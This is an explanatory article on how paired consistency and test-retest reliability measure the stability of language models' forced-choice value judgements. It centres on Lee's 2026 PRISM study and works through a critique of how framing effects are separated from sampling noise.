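# Paired consistency and test-retest reliability as measures of stability in language models' value judgements

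## Why a model's answer to a value question can change

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far, and builds a reply by picking one at a time. People ask these models questions about values, and researchers study which values the answers favour. Such a measurement means little if the answer changes when nothing relevant has changed. Two checks with roots in psychological testing can detect such changes. Test-retest reliability measures whether a model gives the same answer to the same question on another occasion, and paired consistency measures whether it gives the same answer to different versions of one question.

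Suppose a patient on an infectious-disease ward wants to go home tonight, but the staff won't know whether the patient is still contagious until a test result arrives tomorrow. A model is asked whether to (A) keep the patient in isolation until then or (B) let the patient leave. It must reply with one letter, a format researchers call forced choice. Its reply is a value judgement, a choice between values or courses of action where no agreed correct answer exists. Here A stands for security and B for self-direction, the freedom to decide for oneself. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, put thousands of dilemmas of this general type to eight models, with security and self-direction among the competing values.

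A model may answer A the first time a tester asks a question and B the second time because the tester changed the wording. For example, "the patient wants to leave" might become "the patient is refusing to stay", while the ward, the risk and the deadline stay the same. The base condition is the content that stays fixed, which consists of the competing values, the setting, the severity and the deadline. Each wording of it is a variant. A model shows framing sensitivity when the probability that it makes a given choice differs between variants of the same base condition.

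A model's answer can also change when the wording stays the same but the options swap places, so that A now stands for what B did before. Some models have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option for its place or label rather than its content. Such a model can answer A both times and so reverse its decision. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two moral violations was worse and presented every pair in both orders, reasoning that a decision-maker's conclusion should not depend on which option comes first.

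Earlier conversation can also affect the answer, since the probabilities depend on all the text the model is given. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of models choosing which of two patients to favour for a transplant, tests this separately by removing the record of earlier questions and answers. It also shuffles the order of the cases and swaps the two patients' positions, each as a separate change.

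Even if the tester changes nothing, a model can answer A on one run and B on the next. Many services pick each word partly by chance, and the arithmetic inside the model can differ very slightly between runs. Both count as stochastic noise, which is any change in the answer to an identical prompt while the model itself stays the same. Companies also sometimes update a model without announcing it, and a change in the answer caused by a changed model or service is called drift.

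Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, adds two sources of variation outside the model. Human or automated judges may disagree about how to score a reply, and any set of test questions is only a sample of those a researcher might have asked. Forced-choice questions largely remove the need for judges, because a program can record which letter the model chose. The results still depend on which questions were sampled, so a different set of two hundred dilemmas would give a somewhat different picture of the same model.

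### From probabilities to a letter

Chance can affect a model's answer in the last step of the computation, when the program chooses a token (a word or piece of a word). The network produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The program can then always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*), or it can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten.

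Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters this draw. The program divides every logit by the temperature *T* before it applies softmax. With only two tokens in play, A with score *a* and B with score *b*, the probability of A is

P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

and so depends only on the gap between the scores, divided by *T*. A low temperature stretches the gap and pushes the larger probability towards 1. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for four candidate words to follow "So long and thanks for". The leading candidate has a probability of about 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software generally treats temperature zero as an instruction to decode greedily.

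For example, the scores for A and B might be 2.4 and 2.0 on the hospital question, and 5.0 and 2.0 on a more lopsided question.

| Temperature | P(A), hospital question | P(A), lopsided question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | more than 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A tester who asks the hospital question a hundred times at temperature 1 gets about sixty As and forty Bs, and two of those answers picked at random differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. At temperature zero, the same model with the same scores answers A every time. It also answers A every time on the lopsided question, so the tester can no longer tell from the answers which question was close. The model's lean towards A is no stronger than before, because the setting only keeps the weaker option from coming up.

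The two-token case is a simplification, because a model often writes a few sentences before it chooses a letter. Each token in those sentences is drawn in the same way and affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so an early "however" can change the final choice. Wasson and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities of the first token directly, which also meant they did not have to ask each question many times. They acknowledge that this method measures the answer before any reasoning, and that models that elaborate first may reach different conclusions.

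Anthropic documents a temperature range from 0.0 to 1.0, with a default of 1.0, and warns that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Greedy decoding always yields the same string only if the probabilities are identical on every run, which a commercial service does not guarantee. Some newer models do not let the tester set the temperature at all. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores any temperature a user sends. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 nano accepts only the default value of 1. Lee reports running GPT-5 nano and seven other models at temperature 0 through OpenRouter, so there is some doubt about the temperature GPT-5 nano actually used.

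### The same form twice, or two forms of the same thing

Psychologists faced this problem with people long before language models existed. If people fill in a questionnaire in March and again in April, the agreement between their two sets of answers gives the test-retest reliability. This number is hard to interpret because remembering the first answers raises agreement, while tiredness, a different mood or a change of mind can lower it. Parallel-forms reliability compares answers to two questionnaires that ask different questions about the same content, so remembering a particular question doesn't help. However, it is difficult to show that the two questionnaires do cover the same content.

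In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) adapts both ideas to models. The workflow has six stages, from stating the research goal to reporting the findings, and requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. It doesn't require a reliability test when a researcher uses a model once to write some experimental materials. But any study of a model's values describes the model's own patterns of behaviour, so the researcher must test reliability before interpreting the scores.

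Lin defines test-retest reliability for a model as consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings. When people are retested, their memory of the first test can affect their answers. A model accessed through a programming interface carries nothing over between sessions, so a tester can ask the hospital question in a hundred fresh sessions without earlier answers affecting later ones. The procedure therefore measures the spread of a model's answers to one fixed input, rather than whether a trait lasts, as it does in people.

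Two runs give very little information about how much a model's answers vary. Lin suggests anywhere from 5 to 100 runs, depending on that variation, or a rule that fixes the precision in advance, such as repeating the question until the 95 per cent confidence interval for an average score on a five-point scale has narrowed to 0.2 either way. Forced choices are coarser than five-point ratings and need more runs. If a model's true share of A answers is 60 per cent, a hundred independent runs estimate it only to within about ten percentage points either way.

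The lack of memory also changes the effect of waiting between tests. With people, an interval of some weeks gives them time to forget their first answers. A model doesn't carry its answers into a fresh session, so waiting makes the repeat no more independent, but it does give the company time to change the model. Repeats within the hour mostly show stochastic noise, whereas repeats a month apart show a mix of noise and drift that cannot be separated using a single agreement figure from the later date.

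Even in a new session, chat websites may bring in stored memories or a user's standing instructions, so Lin recommends using the programming interface and recording the exact model version. Some research software also saves replies and returns the saved copy when a question is repeated. The answers would then match perfectly without showing that the model's judgement is stable. To prevent this, Lin recommends switching off the saving or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Switching it off seems better where possible, because a new identifier means the prompt is no longer strictly identical.

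The parallel-forms method applies more directly to language models. The tester writes prompts with the same meaning but different wording and checks whether the answers change. Lin suggests replacing a question with a statement, labelling options with numbers instead of letters, reordering the options, and changing the punctuation. If changing "(A), (B)" to "1., 2." substantially alters the answers, the test is measuring features of the prompt rather than the intended value. Paired consistency is a parallel-forms method in which the forms are versions of a dilemma.

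Researchers can also test whether a model's answers are stable across model versions and technical settings such as temperature, which has no counterpart in the testing of people. Lin argues that researchers still need to retest at temperature zero because outputs can vary between calls, and that setting the temperature to zero does not test sensitivity to wording or model version.

### Checking answers that nobody can mark

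All this would matter less if testers could check the answers. A tester who knows that 7 times 8 is 56 can tell from one attempt that a model answering 54 is wrong. The hospital question has no answer key, so a single reply of A could come from a strong lean towards security, a nearly random choice or a bias towards the letter A. Repeating the question and asking it in a different form are among the few ways to tell these apart.

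Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) generalise this argument in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. People hold different and sometimes irreconcilable values, so there is no single correct target to score a model against. But anyone who wants a model to follow any set of values needs its decisions to stay the same while the morally relevant facts do, and to be able to change when those facts change. A tester can check this from the model's behaviour alone, without deciding who is right about security and freedom. They describe this consistency and responsiveness as a minimum requirement for alignment (getting AI systems to act on human norms, values or intentions), not as a target.

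Under the second half of their condition, not every change counts as a failure. If the new version of the hospital story mentions that the patient lives with someone whose immune system is weak, a switch from B to A may be sensible. For such cases, Libert and colleagues also propose raising the risk of infection step by step with everything else fixed. The model may switch at some point from letting the patient go to keeping the patient in, but it should not then switch back and forth. Wasson and colleagues test for coherence across several questions. If a model judges one violation worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, it should judge the first worse than the third, since otherwise its choices fit no ranking of the three. Neither check requires the tester to know the right ranking.

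It is less clear that a model should always give the same answer to an identical question. Libert and colleagues count a near-even split in answers against a model, because two patients in the same position would get opposite advice. Wasson and colleagues are more open to variation, citing the view that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. One of their statistical tests allows for a mixture of rankings, though they grant that a high-stakes setting with a fixed protocol may call for a single ranking. Which view is better depends on what the system is for, and the case for uniform treatment looks stronger in a hospital. The argument for accommodating different moral commitments does not justify a choice that depends on which option came first.

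A change that follows a rewording can also be misread. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) argues that an apparent difference in values has no clear interpretation if an equivalent format would reverse it. But a tester who rewords the hospital question once and sees the answer change from A to B does not yet know that the wording caused the change. At temperature 1, with the scores in the table above, the model would have given a different second answer to the original wording almost half the time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore first puts the same scenario to the same model several times and records how widely the verdicts vary. It then uses that variation as a baseline for interpreting verdicts that change after a scenario has been altered.

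## How the two scores were defined and what they showed

Lee introduced the two scores as a pair in April 2026 in a study of how eight language models choose when values conflict. The study uses a set of forced-choice questions called PRISM, short for Profile-based Reasoning Integrity Stack Measurement. Lee mainly wanted to rank values by how often each model picks them, and used the scores to check how much the choices depend on wording and chance.

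The questions cover three layers of what Lee calls an "Authority Stack": the values a model favours, the kinds of evidence it finds convincing, and the sources it trusts. The published consistency figures are for the values layer.

### Ten values and 14,175 dilemmas

The list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in *Basic Human Values* derives ten values from problems that people everywhere face: their biological needs, their dealings with one another, and the survival of their groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others.

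| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance, and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
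| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so self-direction at the bottom of the table is also a neighbour of universalism at the top. The closer two values lie, in either direction, the more similar the motives behind them. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when pursuing success gets in the way of helping a friend. Samples from 67 nations support this structure. People differ much more in which values matter most to them than in which values they find hard to combine.

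A forced choice suits this theory fairly well. Schwartz (2022) points out that people can pursue competing values at different times and in different settings, but not in a single act, and a model's one-letter reply is a single act.

*AI Integrity* (Lee, 2026), a companion paper that sets out the ideas behind PRISM, explains why the study uses Schwartz's list. Researchers have tested the theory in more than 80 countries, and the circle predicts which trade-offs should be hardest. The list also keeps the number of questions manageable, because ten values make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, whereas a later version of the theory with 19 values would make 171.

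For the main study, Lee crossed the 45 pairs with seven professional domains, three levels of severity and three deadlines. The domains are healthcare, defence, law, education, business, technology and the environment, and counselling or personal care. This gives 45 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 2,835 base conditions. The hospital question, in which a patient wants to leave before a test result arrives, would fit a base condition that sets security against self-direction in healthcare with an immediate deadline.

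Each base condition has five variants, which makes 14,175 scenarios per layer. Each model wrote its own stories, so no two models answered exactly the same questions. Lee ran the scenarios on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mimo V2 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Lite, GPT-5 Nano, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 35B, and collected 366,120 answers across the three layers.

Each value's main result is its win-rate, the share of dilemmas involving that value in which the model picks it. Universalism had the highest win-rate in four models and security in the other four. The win-rates show why domain and deadline have to stay fixed within a base condition. In defence, six of the eight models picked security in 95.1 to 99.8 per cent of the dilemmas where it was an option. All eight picked it more often under an immediate deadline than over the long term, by between 2.6 and 21.4 percentage points.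 A tester who compared an urgent dilemma with a long-term one could easily mistake the deadline's effect for instability.

### The two formulas

The five answers a model gives to the five variants of one base condition form a quintet. The Paired Consistency Score (PCS) is the share of quintets in which all five answers favour the same value:

PCS = (quintets with 5 of 5 answers the same) / (all quintets)

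The quintet for the hospital question counts towards the score only if the model favours the same value, such as security, in all five versions. Favouring security in four versions and self-direction in one lowers the score as much as a three-to-two split. A PCS of 60 per cent means that the model was unanimous on 60 per cent of the base conditions, but the score does not measure how badly the model split on the rest. The name is slightly misleading, since the formula compares answers in groups of five rather than in pairs.

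For Test-Retest Reliability (TRR), Lee put a subset of the scenarios to the same model again after three to four weeks, with the wording unchanged, and counted how many choices matched:

TRR = (retested prompts with the same choice both times) / (all retested prompts)

If a tester repeats 200 prompts and 190 of the choices match, the TRR is 95 per cent. Lee calls the remaining 5 per cent the flip rate. A TRR of 95 per cent and a PCS of 60 per cent are not directly comparable, because only two answers have to match in a retest, while all five have to match in a quintet.

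### What the models scored

Lee gives the lowest and highest figure among the eight models, without saying which model had which.

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| PCS (all five answers the same) | 57.4% | 69.2% |
| At least three of five answers the same | 100% | 100% |
| TRR | 91.7% | 98.6% |
| Flip rate | 1.4% | 8.3% |

Between 31 and 43 per cent of quintets contained at least one answer that differed from the majority. Lee measured consistency in only four of the seven domains: defence, healthcare, education, and counselling or personal care. Those four contain 1,620 base conditions. If all of them entered the score, the least consistent model gave the same answer to all five variants in about 930 conditions, and the most consistent in about 1,120. The restriction is odd for PCS, because the score needs only the five variants, which the design calls for in every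 domain. Lee lists the restriction as a limitation and suggests extending the measurement to all seven domains.

A model that flipped a coin for each answer would also score the 100 per cent shown in the second row, because with two options and five answers, at least three answers always match. The score therefore does not confirm that the models have "genuine, measurable preferences", although Lee reads it that way.

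The unanimous quintets are better evidence of a preference, because five coin flips would all match only about 6 per cent of the time. All eight models gave unanimous answers far more often than that, so their choices depend on the values in the dilemma or on something else that stays the same across its variants.

Some models had their highest PCS in defence and others their lowest, while scores tended to be lower in education. Security often wins in defence, but this does not guarantee a high PCS there, because security appears in only 9 of the 45 pairs and the other 36 can still be close. Retest agreement was highest in defence and healthcare, where it often reached 100 per cent, and slightly lower in education and personal care.

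The differences between pairs of values are more informative. Hedonism versus universalism came close to full consistency, while security versus universalism was among the least consistent pairs. Lee explains this with Schwartz's circle, by saying that models are most sensitive to framing when the competing values are next to each other and share a motive, and least sensitive when they are far apart.

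The explanation doesn't fit Schwartz's circle of values, because security isn't next to universalism. Security is four steps from universalism, past benevolence, tradition and conformity, while hedonism is only three steps away in the other direction, past self-direction and stimulation. Schwartz puts tradition and conformity in a single wedge, and counting them as one step makes the two distances equal. Schwartz also uses universalism and security as opposite ends of an example about voting, where support for a left-wing party goes with universalism and against security. Although Schwartz calls both "boundary values", because they mainly concern other people's interests but also affect how people pursue their own, this doesn't make them adjacent.

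The win-rates suggest a simpler explanation. Models favour universalism and security most, so a dilemma between them is often a near-tie, and a small change in the story can change the choice. Models tend to rank hedonism low, so they usually choose universalism over it, and a new story rarely changes that. Consistent with this explanation, Lee reports that models whose choices concentrate on a few favoured values tend to have a higher PCS than models whose choices are more evenly spread. If this explanation is right, a low PCS partly reflects how many near-ties the questions contain, as well as how easily wording sways the model.

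This explanation would be easy to test with win-rates and consistency scores for each pair and each model. Each pair has at most 36 quintets per model in the four domains, so the figures for single pairs would be rough, but the overall trend should show. A simpler check would be whether the models with the lowest PCS also had the lowest TRR. If they did, noise would be a likely cause of some of the split quintets. This can't be checked from the published ranges, which give only the lowest and highest figures.

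### From two scores to a diagnosis

Lee combines the scores in a two-by-two table, in which each cell names a condition that a model might be in.

| | High PCS | Low PCS |
|---|---|---|
| High TRR | Stable hierarchy | Framing sensitivity |
| Low TRR | Stochastic instability | Structural incoherence |

A model in the top row gives the same answer whenever a tester repeats a prompt, so chance has little influence on its answers. If it gives different answers to different variants of the prompt, the variants must be responsible. Lee places all eight models in the top right cell, with high TRR and a PCS described as low to moderate, and concludes that instability in models' value judgements comes mainly from framing, not stochastic noise.

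This is a reasonable first reading of the numbers. Lee's advice to use several variants of each dilemma when testing a model's values is sound whatever the exact share of noise. A tester who used only one version of each would see the high retest agreement and not know that another version might get a different answer.

The table is less convincing as a diagnostic tool because it has no cut-offs for "high" and "low" and no column for moderate scores, which Lee says some of the models have. The closest thing to a threshold is in the research plan in *AI Integrity*, where Lee counts a phase of the work as successful if TRR reaches 0.75 on at least 80 per cent of value pairs.

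Models should also rarely fall in the bottom left cell, which combines a low TRR with a high PCS, because noise that changes a model's answers to a repeated prompt should change its answers to the variants as well. Drift could produce this combination if a model's answers all favoured the same value on each test date, but that value changed between dates. Lee's label for the cell, stochastic instability, would then be wrong.

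A model with no ranking of values could also end up in the wrong cell. Suppose its choice depends entirely on incidental words in the story, such as whether the patient has a name. At temperature zero it would still give nearly the same answer every time to the same story, so its TRR would be high and its PCS low. The table would class it as sensitive to framing, although structural incoherence describes it better. The eight models are too consistent for this to be true for every pair of values, but it could be true for some pairs.

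### "Integrity Hallucination"

Lee's *AI Integrity* calls the problem that the table is meant to diagnose "Integrity Hallucination". It defines this as giving different value judgements on scenarios with the same structure, and producing plausible ethical statements without a coherent set of values behind them. "Hallucination" usually refers to a model stating something false as if it were true. Here there is no correct answer, so the fault is that the model's answers don't match each other.

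Lee proposes three mechanisms and grades them by how much they should concern an organisation using the model. Lee regards stochastic variation that leaves the win-rates over many dilemmas unchanged as benign, and suggests adjusting the temperature. Framing sensitivity is a moderate concern, because the model has a ranking of values but a change of perspective can overturn it. Structural incoherence is a severe concern, because the win-rates show no consistent pattern and an auditor has no ranking to examine.

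Of these mechanisms, only structural incoherence matches the part of the definition about having no coherent values underneath. A model with noisy answers but steady win-rates has a coherent ranking, by Lee's own description, and so does a model with a ranking that framing can overturn. The term makes more sense as a name for the symptom, a change of answer between scenarios that should be equivalent, with the mechanisms as possible causes.

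The term "Integrity Hallucination" predates the two scores. The AI Integrity Organization's *AI Integrity Mission to UNESCO*, a fundraising page for a conference trip, says the organisation found Integrity Hallucination in major models using 11,340 dilemmas. Lee also cites earlier experiments on ten models in which consistency ranged from 62 to 94 per cent, depending on the pair of values. Those percentages are not comparable with the PCS range of 57.4 to 69.2, which compares whole models.

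### Definitions that change between papers

In Lee's other papers, PCS refers to a different score. In *AI Integrity*, also from April 2026, Lee expands it as "Perspective Consistency Score" and describes it as the stability of a model's choice across five versions of a dilemma, written from the viewpoints of different people involved. In the hospital case, these might be the patient, a nurse and someone in the next bed. *AI Integrity and the PRISM Framework*, a preprint from early March 2026, already uses that name, so "Paired" seems to be the newer expansion.

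The scale also differs. The share of unanimous quintets can range from 0 to 1, but *AI Integrity* gives PCS a range of 0.33 to 1. A minimum of 0.33 would make sense for a score based on three answers, because if two favour A and one favours B, only one of the three possible pairs of answers matches. With five answers and two options, the same calculation cannot go below 0.4, the result of a three-to-two split. The minimum of 0.33 may therefore belong to another score in the same list, the Scenario Replication Score (SRS), which uses three answers and has the same stated range.

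In *AI Integrity*, SRS also takes the place that PCS has in the main study. It measures whether a model makes the same choice in three independently written scenarios for one base condition. Lee combines it with TRR in a table of four rows:

| TRR | SRS | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Genuine value hierarchy |
| High | Low | Framing sensitivity |
| Low | High | Stochastic noise |
| Low | Low | Structural incoherence |

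The diagnoses are almost the same as in the two-by-two table, but the evidence for them is different. Describing the same patient and ward from a new viewpoint is a change of framing in the ordinary sense. Three independently written scenarios could involve different patients, illnesses and risks, which a model might have good reason to treat differently. A researcher who reports "framing sensitivity in Lee's sense" should therefore say which score the finding is based on.

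PRISM also has more than one version. Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, a second companion paper from April, uses the framework to flag models with extreme rankings, such as a model that almost always favours security. This version has 15 levels of severity and four deadlines. With 45 pairs and seven domains, that makes 18,900 scenarios per layer. Lee tested seven models, six of which are also in the main study, and noted that GPT-5 Nano has no adjustable temperature setting. This design has no variants, but Lee writes that the five-variant data are "now being collected" and plans to use them for a further set of warning signs.

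Some rankings change greatly between the two designs. Lee reports that in the seven-model data every model, including Claude Haiku 4.5, ranks evidence from personal experience in the bottom half of the ten evidence types. In the eight-model study, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks it first, with a win-rate of 77.0 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast ranks academic sources as the most trustworthy in the seven-model data, but ranks government sources first in the eight-model study.

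Lee collected both sets of data in the spring of 2026, but they give opposite answers about what Claude Haiku finds convincing. The cause could be the scenarios, the severity levels, a change in the models or something else, and the results concern evidence and sources, not values. Neither PCS nor TRR can detect such a reversal, because each compares answers within a single design.

The April papers appear to exist only in their first versions, so these differences remain unresolved, and outsiders can do little about them. Lee declares a role as founder and chief executive of the AI Integrity Organization, a Swiss-registered nonprofit that runs the PRISM evaluations, and reports no external funding for the research. The organisation has a stake in the subject, since its fundraising page describes plans to promote its own index as "a necessary audit tool". This makes independent replication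 more important, though it is no reason to dismiss the figures.

The April study cannot be replicated exactly at present because the organisation keeps the scenario texts, scoring algorithms and threshold values private. When a model's choice changes across the five versions of a dilemma, nobody outside the organisation can read them and judge whether they describe the same situation. The organisation was more open with its previous study, *AI Integrity and the PRISM Framework*, which links to a complete dataset for 113,400 forced choices by ten models.

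## How to separate framing from noise

PCS can be well below TRR even in a model that framing does not affect, because PCS requires five answers to match and TRR requires only two. A high TRR and a lower PCS are therefore not enough to support Lee's conclusion that framing causes most of the instability. To see how much framing adds, a reader has to put both scores on the same scale, which Lee does not do. The conversion uses only the published ranges and elementary probability. The figures below are derived this way and do not appear in Lee's papers.

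### Two matching answers or five

A model that answered the hospital question by flipping a coin would give the same answer to two identical prompts half the time, so its TRR would be 50 per cent. The chance of five answers all matching is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so its PCS would be 6.25 per cent. Its majority agreement would be 100 per cent, the same as for each of the eight models.

The scales also differ for models that do have a preference. If a model picks security with the same probability *p* on every variant and every repeat, its expected scores are

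TRR = p² + (1 − p)²

PCS = p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵

| Probability of choosing security | Expected TRR | Expected PCS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% |

Framing has no effect in any row of this table. But a model that picks security nine times out of ten, whatever the wording, has a PCS 23 points below its TRR, and someone comparing the raw scores might call it sensitive to framing. Rescaling both scores so that random answers score 0 and perfect agreement scores 100 still leaves an 8-point gap for this model, with TRR at 64 and PCS at 56.

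### Counting matching pairs

A better method is to break each quintet into pairs. Five answers make ten pairs, and the number of matching pairs depends only on how the answers split.

| Split of the five answers | Matching pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 4–1 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 3–2 | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The average share over all quintets is the cross-variant agreement, *B*, which is the probability that answers to two different variants of one base condition match. It is directly comparable with same-prompt agreement, *W*, the probability that two answers to the same prompt match. TRR already estimates *W*, provided the model has not changed between the two dates.

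Lee doesn't publish how many of the split quintets were 4–1 and how many were 3–2, so each PCS gives a range for *B*, the cross-variant agreement. A PCS of 57.4 per cent means that 42.6 per cent of quintets are split. *B* is 74.4 per cent if they all split 3–2 and 83.0 per cent if they all split 4–1. For a PCS of 69.2 per cent, *B* is between 81.5 and 87.7 per cent.

Putting the two scores in the same units narrows the gap between them but does not eliminate it. Answers to two prompt variants disagree somewhere between 12 and 26 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 to 8.3 per cent for identical prompts.

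### What noise alone would do

Would noise at the level of the retests be enough to split that many quintets? The arithmetic is easier with *v* = p(1 − p), which is zero when a model is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. If *p* is the same for all five variants, then

same-prompt agreement = 1 − 2v

five-way agreement = 1 − 5v + 5v²

The noisiest of the eight models has a TRR of 91.7 per cent. If all its base conditions are equally noisy, *v* is 0.0415 and the expected PCS is 80.1 per cent. In practice, some dilemmas are much closer than others. At the opposite extreme, the model chooses at random with equal odds on 16.6 per cent of conditions and always gives the same answer on the rest, which produces the same TRR but an expected PCS of 84.4 per cent. Any other mixture of steady and noisy conditions with this TRR gives an expected PCS between those two values.

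| Same-prompt agreement | PCS expected from noise alone | PCS range in Lee's study |
|---|---|---|
| 91.7% | 80.1–84.4% | 57.4–69.2% |
| 98.6% | 96.5–97.4% | 57.4–69.2% |

So noise alone cannot explain the results. Even if the noisiest model were also the one with the highest PCS, that PCS would be about 11 points lower than noise alone would produce. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap either. Lee collected 25,920 responses in the consistency tests, or 3,240 per model if divided evenly, and with that many responses chance would move either score by only a few points. The choices of all eight models therefore depend on something that differs between variants.

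Lee writes that the differences between variants "cannot be attributed to random sampling". This is nearly right for a model with a test-retest reliability (TRR) of 98.6 per cent, because noise would split only about 3 per cent of its quintets. But it is wrong for a model with a TRR of 91.7 per cent, because noise alone would split 16 to 20 per cent of its quintets, and at most 43 per cent actually split.

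### Splitting the disagreement in two

The remaining step is to work out how much of the disagreement comes from framing and how much from noise. Suppose a model chooses security with probability 0.9 when the patient "wants to leave" and 0.6 when the patient "is refusing to stay". Two answers to the first wording match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two answers to the second match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so same-prompt agreement averages 0.67. An answer to the first wording matches an answer to the second with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

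The difference between 0.67 and 0.58 is 0.09, which is the square of 0.3, the distance between the two probabilities. This is no coincidence. For any two variants with probabilities *p* and *q*,

same-prompt agreement = 1 − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

cross-variant agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

difference = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

With five variants, the difference is the average of (p − q)² over the ten pairs. That average always equals twice the sample variance of the five probabilities:

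W − B = 2s²

Here *s*² is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by four. The difference is zero if the model has the same probability on all five variants, and it can never be negative. Disagreement between variants therefore has two parts:

1 − B = (1 − W) + (W − B)

The term 1 − W is the disagreement that a tester would get anyway by repeating a prompt. The term W − B is what changing the variant adds. Dividing it by the total gives the framing share of the disagreement:

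framing share = (W − B) / (1 − B)

In the two-wording example the share is 0.09 / 0.42, or about 21 per cent. The share is this small even though the wording moves the probability by 30 points, because the model is close to evenly split on the stronger wording. Its answers to that wording often disagree even when the question stays the same. If a model always picks security on four variants and self-direction on one, *W* is 100 per cent, *B* is 60 per cent and framing accounts for all of the disagreement.

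### What the published ranges leave open

Because Lee does not pair the scores by model, the framing share has to be worked out for every combination of extremes.

| PCS | TRR | Cross-variant agreement | Framing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.4% | 98.6% | 74.4–83.0% | 92–95% |
| 69.2% | 98.6% | 81.5–87.7% | 89–92% |
| 57.4% | 91.7% | 74.4–83.0% | 51–68% |
| 69.2% | 91.7% | 81.5–87.7% | 33–55% |

For a single model, the published ranges are compatible with a framing share anywhere from about 33 to 95 per cent. Lee's claim that framing is the main cause holds for any model with a TRR of 94 per cent or more, because its framing share must be above half whatever its PCS. For models with a lower TRR, whether the claim holds depends on figures that the paper doesn't report.

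The claim is probably true of most of the eight models. A share near 33 per cent would require that the model with the most retest flips also had the highest PCS, and that nearly all of its split quintets were 4–1. Noise lowers both TRR and PCS, so this is the least likely pairing. Publishing each model's TRR, PCS and proportion of 4–1 splits would settle the question without revealing any of the private scenarios.

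Drift in the model between the two tests would strengthen the claim. The algebra for two wordings also works for two dates, with *p* and *q* as the model's probabilities in March and April. If the model drifted, the TRR is lower than the agreement a tester would have found on a single day, so the true *W* and the framing share are both higher.

A large W − B doesn't show that wording is the cause, because it includes the effect of everything that differs between variants. Lee balanced the assignment of options to A and B across the whole set of scenarios, but does not say whether the assignment also changed within quintets. If it did, a preference for the letter A would count towards the framing share. The share also depends on temperature, since a low temperature suppresses noise but leaves the differences between variants in place.

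### A cell that noise cannot fill

The same algebra shows that Lee's two-by-two table mislabels the cell that combines a low TRR with a high PCS as "stochastic instability". Since W − B cannot be negative, the expected agreement between answers to different variants cannot exceed that between answers to the same prompt.

This limits PCS. At least 40 per cent of the pairs in a split quintet match, so if same-prompt agreement is W, the expected PCS is at most (W − 0.4) / 0.6. A model with a same-prompt agreement of 70 per cent therefore has an expected PCS of at most 50 per cent, though it may score higher by chance in a small sample.

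Drift can lower TRR without lowering PCS. Suppose a model always answers consistently on a given day, but an update between March and April reverses its choice on 30 per cent of base conditions. Its PCS is 100 per cent in both months, and its TRR is 70 per cent. A badly chosen retest sample could have a similar effect if the repeated prompts were more evenly balanced dilemmas than the rest. Repeating the prompts on the same day would distinguish the two causes, because a model that had only drifted would then give matching answers.

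Noise alone can put a model in another cell of the table. A model that picks security with probability 0.8 on every variant has a TRR of 68 per cent and a PCS of 33 per cent. Both are low, so the model falls under "structural incoherence", the most severe condition in Lee's scheme. Yet its lean towards security never changes, and its win-rates over many dilemmas would be steady, so its noise is benign under the same scheme.

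Replacing PCS with the gap between *W* and *B* fixes this, because all four combinations can then occur.

| | Small gap (W − B) | Large gap (W − B) |
|---|---|---|
| High same-prompt agreement | Stable answers | Answers depend on the variant |
| Low same-prompt agreement | Noise | Noise, and answers depend on the variant |

Like the original, this version cannot tell a tester whether a model has coherent values.

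### Why one answer per variant is not enough

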